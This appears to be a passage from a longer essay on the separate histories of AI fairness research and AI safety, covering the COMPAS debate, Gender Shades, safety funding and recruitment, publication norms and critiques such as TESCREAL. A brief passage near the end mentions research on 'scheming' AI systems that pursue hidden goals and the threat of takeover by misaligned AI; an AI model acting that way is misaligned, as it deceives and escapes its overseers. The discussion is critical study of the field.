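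Barocas was also working on the legal side of the problem with Andrew Selbst, a lawyer and former electrical engineer. They told the US employment regulator that their forthcoming article would explain how data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally and how such cases would fare under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work.

Title VII recognises two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. A claim of intentional disparate treatment over the hiring model would probably fail if nobody at the company meant to turn women away. A disparate impact claim looks more promising, but an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity if it predicts who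 will do well in the job. Data mining is meant to find such predictors, so the defence may be easiest to make for the systems that worry people.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, also pointed out a tension between two theories of what discrimination law is for. One, *anticlassification*, is that the law should stop people from sorting others by race or sex. The other, *antisubordination*, is that it should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups down. An engineer who wants to correct the hiring model's scores for women may have to use the applicants' sex to do it, which is justified under antisubordination but may be forbidden under anticlassification. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the problem required re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

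### The COMPAS dispute

In 2014, police in a Florida suburb arrested Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old, and a friend for burglary and petty theft. They had tried to ride away on a child's bicycle and scooter but dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. Borden had a juvenile record for misdemeanours, and a program called COMPAS scored her risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10. It had given a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old shoplifter who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, and Prater was in prison for another theft.

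ProPublica's May 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, opens with these two cases. Courts in several states used COMPAS scores in decisions about bail, probation and sentencing. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, based the scores on 137 questions. None asked about race, but some asked whether a defendant's parents had been to prison or how many of the defendant's friends took drugs.

Two cases prove very little, so the reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched the scores to court records to see who had a new arrest within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Their final comparison covered 7,214 people:

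| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share COMPAS had rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those COMPAS rated higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe emphasised the third row in its reply, which its successor, equivant, summarises in *Response to ProPublica*. A higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups, and the company argued that ProPublica had ignored the different rates at which they reoffended. In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica's reporters answered that the company was describing different statistics from the ones they had published.

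Northpointe's supporters also complained that ProPublica had counted medium scores as higher risk. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, it found that black defendants who were not arrested again were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk.

### Why both sides were right

The two sides were using the same data, and neither had made an arithmetical mistake about its own measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the measures are connected:

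FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the system wrongly labels high risk.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of people who do reoffend whom the system wrongly labels low risk.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.

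Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the system labels 60 per cent of them, or 300, as high-risk. Since 60 per cent of its high-risk labels are correct, it must label 500 people high-risk in total. The other 200 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent.

In the second group, 300 people reoffend and 700 do not. The system labels 300 people, including 180 who reoffend, so 120 labels are wrong. Those 120 people are about 17 per cent of the 700 who do not reoffend. Labels are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who do not reoffend are still more than twice as likely to be wrongly labelled if they are in the first group.

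An engineer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40 per cent by labelling another 160 harmless people high risk. Only 39 per cent of that group's high-risk labels would then be correct, so a judge who knew this would have reason to take the label less seriously for that group than for the first.

In the Broward data, the base rate of reoffending was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. By Chouldechova's formula, if COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the lower base rate alone would have made the false positive rate 27 per cent for white defendants, compared with 45 per cent for black defendants. Most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

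Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups:* of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent reoffend.
- *Balance for the negative class:* people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
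- *Balance for the positive class:* people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Call the average score of people who do not reoffend x, and that of people who do y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If p is 0.5 in one group, x must equal 1 − y. If p is 0.3 in the other, x must be about 0.43 × (1 − y). Since balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1.

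A system can therefore meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, it could give everyone the same score, though that would be useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to risk estimates made by human judges as well as those made by software, so going back to human judgement does not avoid the conflict.

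### Choosing between the measures

Neither result establishes which measure a court should prefer. A judge reading a score mainly needs to know how often it is right, which is what Northpointe reported. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova, who described fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", calculated how unequal error rates would affect defendants under a simple sentencing rule. If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, then at the rates ProPublica found, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who did not. If courts instead used the label to offer drug treatment or help with finding work, the same errors could benefit the defendants wrongly labeled high-risk.

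Both sides also relied on the base rate, which measured arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing. The formula would still hold, but a score that was "right" about black defendants might partly be predicting what the police would do. ProPublica quotes a Canadian study that raised this possibility about another risk score. The Broward records alone can't show how much of the difference comes from policing, because they omit crimes that led to no arrest.

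ProPublica had also made a mistake in preparing its data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data included too many reoffenders, and the overall two-year reoffending rate should have been 36.2 per cent instead of 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values, the kind of figure Northpointe relied on. It hardly affects the two error rates, because each is calculated only from people who reoffended or only from people who did not. ProPublica's main finding was about those error rates, so it still holds.

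ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age, sex, criminal record and later conduct, and found that black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. This result is harder to interpret because COMPAS used other information, such as whether a defendant had a job. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, said that leaving out poverty and joblessness because they go along with race would make the score less accurate. He may be right, but including them means that a defendant's disadvantages can raise their score.

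### Gender Shades

The fairness researchers soon had their own conference, FAT*, which grew out of FAT/ML and similar workshops. It first met at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018. The asterisk, which programmers use to mean "anything", signalled a wider scope than machine learning. The organisers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, social science and law (FAT* 2018). Chouldechova and colleagues presented a study of software that helps screen calls to a child abuse hotline, and Reuben Binns presented a paper on what fairness researchers could learn from political philosophy. The conference took its present name, FAccT, in January 2020 (FAccT 2023).

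New organisations appeared around the same time. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which Belfield dates to November 2016. He dates the AI Now Institute to November 2017. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker set it up at New York University to study the social effects of AI, so it was closer to the sociotechnical tradition than to the mathematics of fairness.

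*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Existing test collections contained mostly light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They grouped the results by the combination of skin type and sex.

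All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this gap, and separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated it.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions of their systems, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. Amazon's system misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent. The difference suggests that bad publicity made the first three companies act, though nobody had measured earlier versions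 of the Amazon and Kairos systems, and these may also have been improving.

*Gender Shades* avoids the main difficulty of the COMPAS dispute, which was having to choose between definitions of fairness. A company could fix the disparity by making its software more accurate for the people it served worst. That probably helped the companies respond quickly. The fix left open whether software should be sorting people into men and women from their faces at all.

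### Groups, records and the law

Much fairness research compared groups rather than following Dwork and colleagues in comparing individuals. This was probably because anyone with the right records can calculate a group's error rate, while the similarity rule needs a metric that nobody has agreed on. Lawyers also prove disparate impact by comparing groups.

Outside access to records was very important. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because Florida has strong open-records laws, but Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated the scores. The reporters could show which defendants got the wrong label but not why, and defendants rarely had a chance to challenge their scores. The word "accountability" in the field's name covers this problem, which no fairness metric solves.

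Safety researchers who work from a reward function ask whether a single agent will pursue what its user wants. They can test this in a simulation before anyone uses the system. Fairness researchers start with records of how an existing system treated different groups, and ask whether the law or the public should accept the difference.

Starting from a system's errors can also distract people from its purpose. At the first FAT* conference, Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argued in *Interventions over Predictions* that the debate about risk scores should address their purpose as well as their bias and accuracy. In one of ProPublica's cases, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence agreed on a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and sent him to prison for two years.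 On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score. COMPAS could have added the same six months even if its error rates had been equal for every group.

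## How money, careers and places of publication kept the fields apart

By 2018 both fields had problems that computer scientists could work on, sometimes in the same software. But people entered the two fields through different organisations, were paid by different donors and were expected to publish in different places, so those in one field had little reason to meet those in the other.

### How people enter AI safety

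In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton began investigating how AI safety was growing. Their paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), treats the field as an *epistemic community*, a network of people who share beliefs, methods and standards of evidence and use them to try to influence policy.

They started by looking at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, a new charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They also examined the community's own websites. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed mentions a second study, in which alignment researchers described their daily work. An abstract from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the group worked, lists four activities that sustain the community: career advice and web forums, forecasting,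 research, and prize competitions.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed recalls it arguing that everybody worked on AI ethics and nobody worked on existential risk. By that reasoning, the more people went into AI ethics, the stronger the case for new recruits to choose safety. She thinks AI safety now has too much money to count as neglected. The menu on the 80,000 Hours website still puts power-seeking AI first, and discrimination by AI systems is not among the 13 problems it lists.

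Recruiting others also counts as a contribution. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as work to grow, shape or improve AI safety as an intellectual community. *Now What*, a post on LessWrong, describes the usual reasoning that someone who brings in others like herself multiplies her impact, but points out that if everyone did this, nobody would do research. Recruiting similar people also makes the field narrow. Ahmed found that members came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some from philosophy.

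Forecasting affects careers too, because someone who expects AGI in two years is unlikely to start a six-year doctorate. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports that the first round attracted so few forecasts that the organisers made each participant publish at least three comments in later rounds. They wanted people to share their reasoning, but doing so helped competitors, and one top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less for this reason.

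Research grants brought people into AI safety who had never read the forums. Ahmed describes a $20 million pool for safety research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds university science. She also told Hendrix, for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. Some of these professors saw the money as just another grant.

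In September 2022 the same fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Entrants had to argue about those estimates, so an AI ethicist who thought they were the wrong thing to estimate had little to submit.

Anyone can check much of this evidence, since the job boards, grants and prizes were public. But Ahmed and her colleagues started from the recipients of one effective altruist fund, which made them likely to find a community tied to effective altruism. They also did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so they cannot show that it is any more open.

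The route into safety has since become more elaborate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. It also lists institutes with fellowships, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, and funders. A mathematician could follow the whole list without meeting anyone who works on discrimination. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer.

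Some of these routes go through universities. The forum post *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* thanks the institute for its PhD and postdoctoral fellowships and its public list of academics interested in AI safety.

### Who paid for AI safety

For years, AI safety's main funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Holden Karnofsky led. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, were already technical advisers to the foundation. According to public tallies, its AI safety grants totaled about $1 million in 2015, $43 million in 2017 (mostly the OpenAI grant) and $82 million in 2021.

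Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Much smaller grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. In late 2021 it paid about $2.1 million to 34 recipients, according to the report *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Four people wrote the report, including the alignment researchers Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger. Researchers like them can judge a technical proposal quickly, but they may also know the applicants.

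The Long-Term Future Fund usually offered new recipients about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry. A commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked why the fund did not match academic pay, since most individual recipients seemed to be doing academic research. Another replied that prestige and tenure are part of what professors get for their work, and the fund could not offer them. Young researchers who had neither prestige nor tenure had a good reason to leave university for a grant.

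The FTX Future Fund grew much faster. It opened in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million across all its causes, including an estimated $32 million for AI safety. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably not be able to honour many of its grants, and some recipients later had to return money. The collapse also damaged effective altruism's moral reputation.

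Other donors could not easily fill the gap, so the field became dependent on Open Philanthropy again. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, in 327 grants averaging about $37,000. This total is less than half of what FTX's fund had promised to AI safety in about seven months.

Governments soon offered an alternative. Some people on safety forums claim that government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023. Britain announced £100 million that year for the task force that became its AI Safety Institute. This was more than the combined total of roughly $88 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, gave to all its causes. But it was a starting budget for several years and included the cost of running a government body.

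The claim is also hard to support for later years. Britain's research agency ARIA has a £59 million programme on safeguarded AI, Canada promised C$50 million over five years and Australia A$29.9 million over four. These total about $130 million, much less than Coefficient Giving alone has given since January 2024. Adding the British institute's running costs, about £50 million a year, would bring the government total close to Coefficient Giving's. So governments may have overtaken philanthropy if their institutes' budgets count as funding for the field, but probably not in grants open to outside researchers.

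### Who paid for AI ethics

AI ethics had no funder equivalent to Open Philanthropy. Many AI ethics researchers were professors of law, computer science or social science, and their universities paid them to teach as well as to study AI. No total of AI ethics funding includes their salaries.

The best-known early fund was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and others created it in January 2017 with $27 million. It mainly supported the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Two months later, Open Philanthropy made a grant of similar size to OpenAI, a single laboratory that built AI.

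Technology companies paid for some of the research, which gave them a conflict of interest. In 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million for an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. That year Amazon and the NSF each committed $10 million to research on fairness in AI.

Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which Ahmed's paper appeared, told Hendrix in 2024 that practical work on AI lacked the money, attention and coherence of the movement behind AI safety. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar, announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, about the same as Coefficient Giving's recent spending on AI.

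| Funder | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $30 million | One grant to OpenAI, over three years |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $160 million | Commitments to all causes, some never paid |
| Coefficient Giving, from January 2024 | Over $205 million | Grants to groups "navigating transformative AI" |
| British government, 2023 | £100 million | Starting budget for a task force |
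| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, 2017 | $27 million | Initial money for grants on AI in the public interest |
| Humanity AI, 2025 | $500 million | Five-year promise covering jobs, education, culture, democracy and security |

These figures can't show which field has had more money. The last one, for Humanity AI, is money promised but not yet paid, and it covers many subjects that few people would call AI ethics, such as teaching and the arts. A fair comparison would also need to include what companies spend on their own safety and ethics teams, which they rarely publish.

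Most funders supported either AI safety or AI ethics, but not both. Reid Hoffman was an exception, since he funded AI ethics work and also backed OpenAI at its founding. The National Science Foundation has also funded both kinds of research. A researcher who wanted to study a hiring model's discrimination and its misspecified goal in the same project would probably have had to describe the project differently to each funder.

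### Forum posts and peer review

The two fields also reward different kinds of work. A safety researcher can post an experiment on LessWrong and have detailed comments within days. A conference paper takes at least three months, which is a long time for someone who expects superintelligence within the decade. Safety researchers also long lacked their own conference. Andrus and colleagues noted in 2021 that they relied on workshops and panels at larger AI conferences, while fairness researchers had been publishing proceedings since 2018.

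In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, that they were too busy, and that nobody wanted to publish there. The first reason makes sense only if everyone worth talking to is already in the field.

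The Alignment Forum is harder to join than LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

AI ethicists more often publish peer-reviewed articles, many of them based on interviews, history or legal analysis. An ethicist studying the hiring model might spend a year interviewing recruiters and rejected applicants, while a safety researcher could change the model's reward, run a test and post the result in a week. Such a post would probably do little to help an ethicist get promoted at a university, and interviews would be an unusual way to earn trust on the Alignment Forum.

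The difference in where the fields published was not absolute. "Concrete Problems" was a preprint, but the method for learning from human preferences appeared at a major machine-learning conference. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS shaped fairness research, although it was journalism.

Peer review can also exclude people. Jenna Burrell, Metcalf's co-editor, told Hendrix that she knew of many papers on power in AI, including one of her own, that could not get published in a journal or at a conference. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had complained that such papers named power or seemed negative about the research community. Papers get rejected for many reasons, and this is only the editors' account.

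They responded by publishing a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, which included Ahmed's study of an insular community. The contributors reviewed one another's papers, which may have produced better arguments, but many of them shared the same concerns. Safety researchers had also created their own place to publish when the existing ones did not suit them.

### What insularity gained and what it cost

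Safety researchers had some reason to keep to themselves. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". If safety researchers had waited for their approval, they might have produced very little. Close contact also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said he has to vet a stranger who applies to join his team but can just message someone he knows. In *aog's Shortform* on LessWrong, aog argues that close-knit groups help new ideas develop because members share a framework in which an odd idea makes sense.

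Insularity also made some researchers more independent of AI companies. A former OpenAI employee described lawyers and policy and communications staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said most of their comments concerned appearances rather than quality. Researchers at a non-profit can avoid this kind of review. But many non-profits depend on the same few donors, and their staff often come from the companies they study. METR, which tests frontier models, was founded by a former employee of a leading laboratory and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours.

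The clearest harm is wasted work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, rediscover existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Research fashions can also spread quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

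A more serious worry is that researchers will find what they expect. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming" AI systems, those that pursue hidden goals, with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. The paper points out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping group of people who already expect AGI soon. It takes the risk seriously and calls for stronger evidence.

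McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than he expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. This disagreement about fundamental questions is some evidence against the charge of groupthink. But interviews with insiders are less useful for finding objections that never reach the field, such as those of an ethicist who doesn't post on its forums.

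Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for making safety claims easier to check, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. He suggests several levels of disclosure so that researchers can let others check their evidence without publishing dangerous details or trade secrets.

Navaie's evidence includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. He estimates from this that at most about 28 per cent of such papers cite any of these.

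Navaie coded all ten papers himself and describes the pilot as only indicative. New papers can't cite replications that haven't been done yet, so the study should also have searched for later checks. He coded no papers from AI ethics or ordinary machine learning for comparison, and he says independent verification is limited in mainstream AI too. The pilot therefore can't show that insularity caused the problem. Coding ten papers from FAccT would be a simple first comparison.

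The proposal is still useful, because researchers can share a mistaken assumption without anyone being dishonest. Navaie recognises that a laboratory that adopted the rules alone would be at a disadvantage. The field's dependence on a few funders could help here, since Coefficient Giving could pay for outside checks and make them a condition of its larger grants. The choice of checkers would also matter, because Navaie wants both affected communities and other researchers to be able to inspect and contest the evidence. A safety researcher who only asked friends on the Alignment Forum to check the work would not give them that chance.

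## Criticism of AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism

AI safety relied heavily on effective altruists for money and recruits, so critics of effective altruism often became critics of AI safety. Some object to where the field's ideas came from, and others to its values, its unrepresentative membership or the conduct of its best-known supporters. Evidence for one complaint may be irrelevant to another. For example, a donor's fraud doesn't make a forecast about AI less accurate.

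Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. She described effective altruism as overwhelmingly white and male, and argued that it was driving the agenda of AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

### Seven ideologies and a link to eugenics

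The following year Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they believe drive the pursuit of AGI:

| Ideology | Central idea | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | People can go on improving themselves and their societies without limit | The Extropians mailing list |
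| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming, and people should help to bring it about | Yudkowsky's institute in 2000 |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | People will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better | LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | Open Philanthropy |
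| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom's argument about future lives |

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

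There is good evidence of historical connections to eugenics. Globaia's simplified version of the paper for general readers dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley popularised it. Two years later, Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that a society would lose too many of its most talented people because they had fewer children, though he expected other developments to make this irrelevant. In January 2023 he apologised for a 1990s email to the Extropians list that contained a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people.

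But an idea's origin doesn't make it wrong. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists, and fairness researchers detect discrimination using statistical methods the two men developed. Gebru and Torres could reply that they are describing prejudices people still hold. That stronger claim needs evidence about how people at AI companies make decisions today, which Huxley's career and an old email can't provide.

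People labelled TESCREAL also complain that the term lumps opponents together. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently in league with them. The joke is a little unfair, since Goertzel wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* and helped popularise the term "AGI", but Goertzel also rejected the premises of the argument about extinction. The philosopher Seth Lazar, a critic of AI safety, called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in AI's history.

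The TESCREAL grouping looked worse by 2026. In a guide to the dispute published in The Standard, the news agency AFP placed Yudkowsky at one extreme and the investor Marc Andreessen near the other, among people who oppose regulation and accuse their opponents of running a well-financed doomsday "cult". Critics have applied the TESCREAL label to both men, so it doesn't show whether a person wants to ban superintelligence or build it as fast as possible. It is better at explaining why people want to build AGI than why some of them want to stop.

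A related charge is that effective altruists hid their real aims. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes a researcher named Gleiberman, who says the movement's founders were all involved in transhumanism to some degree and used global poverty as a stepping stone towards it. Some effective altruists may have presented poverty to newcomers first because it was easier to explain. But the amount the movement has spent on poverty suggests that the cause was more than a cover story. Singer says in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell.

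Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. This recommendation doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Leveson's method, for instance, starts by listing the losses and hazards of a particular system, which is much harder if the system is meant to do any task.

### What Thorstad does to the calculation

Bostrom argued for reducing extinction risk by multiplying a tiny reduction in that risk by 10¹⁶ future lives. The philosopher David Thorstad counts those lives for the sake of argument but disputes the result. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that if extinction is as likely as many people in AI safety believe, humanity probably won't last long enough for most of those lives to be lived.

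In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries. Now suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, so the gain is:

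v(1 − r + fr)/r − v(1 − r)/r = f × v

Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life.

Bostrom assumes a billion people living for a hundred years each, which makes *v* a billion lives. If this century's risk is 20 per cent, his reduction of one in a hundred million removes 5 × 10⁻⁸ of that risk. The project is therefore worth 50 lives, whereas Bostrom counted a hundred million.

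Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying high. Longtermists often reply that humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. A well-aligned superintelligence, for example, might prevent later disasters. But the later risk would have to stay extremely low for a very long time. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. AI could be very dangerous now and later make civilisation almost perfectly safe, but anyone who relies on this argument needs evidence for both claims.

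Advocates of AI safety can avoid the dispute by counting only the 8 billion people already alive, since a 1 per cent risk of killing them all would still mean 80 million expected deaths. This reply is much stronger, but it assumes that 1 per cent is roughly right and that somebody can reduce the risk at reasonable cost. Singer also reports GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion in donations will save more than 340,000 lives, or about one for every $7,600. At that rate, a billion dollars would save about 130,000 people. A billion dollars of safety research would save as many people in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0016 percentage points, about a six-hundredth of the assumed 1 per cent.

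That sounds easy to achieve, but nobody could confirm it, and some safety research may have raised the risk by helping OpenAI to build ChatGPT. The size of the total risk is also a matter of judgement, because there are no earlier cases from which to calculate it. Free Press Journal reports that an employee at a leading laboratory put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI above 10 per cent. Still, a sceptic can now dispute the probability and the cost without first rejecting a theory about future generations.

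### Who decides which risks count

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk, questioned who was making these judgements. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field depended on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism. Few people hold this combination of views, yet it affects what counts as a catastrophe. If an existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, researchers must decide what that potential is. Someone who hopes humanity will settle other planets may see it as a disaster if civilisation remains small and stable and never leaves Earth, while many people would be happy to live in such a civilisation.

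Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from these hopes for the future, and to judge risks in more diverse and democratic ways. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had helped with the paper but others had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. This is one researcher's account, but the fear was understandable in a field with so few large donors.

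In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued more broadly that technical fixes alone would not make AI safe, because its effects also depend on the society that uses it. They wrote that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which harms matter or whose values a system should follow. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that treating AI as a long-term technical danger lets people avoid legitimate democratic questions.

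These critics have some evidence that a narrow group has unusual access to power. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows who worked on AI policy in Washington, and said on its website that they would help draft legislation. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) describes photographs of at least two of them at a Senate meeting on AI that was closed to journalists and the public. The movement's public support is also narrow. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

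A safety researcher could reply that experts are never a representative sample of the public, and that people don't ignore an epidemiologist's forecast for that reason. The public also seems to share some of the field's worries. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes polling from September 2026 in which 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Another poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development.

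But voters in the first poll ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues, so they may believe it is dangerous without agreeing that it should come first. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but somebody still has to decide whether that is worth the lost schooling. Cremer, Kemp, Lazar and Nelson's argument is strongest for decisions of this kind, because knowing more about AI doesn't give anyone the right to choose for everyone else.

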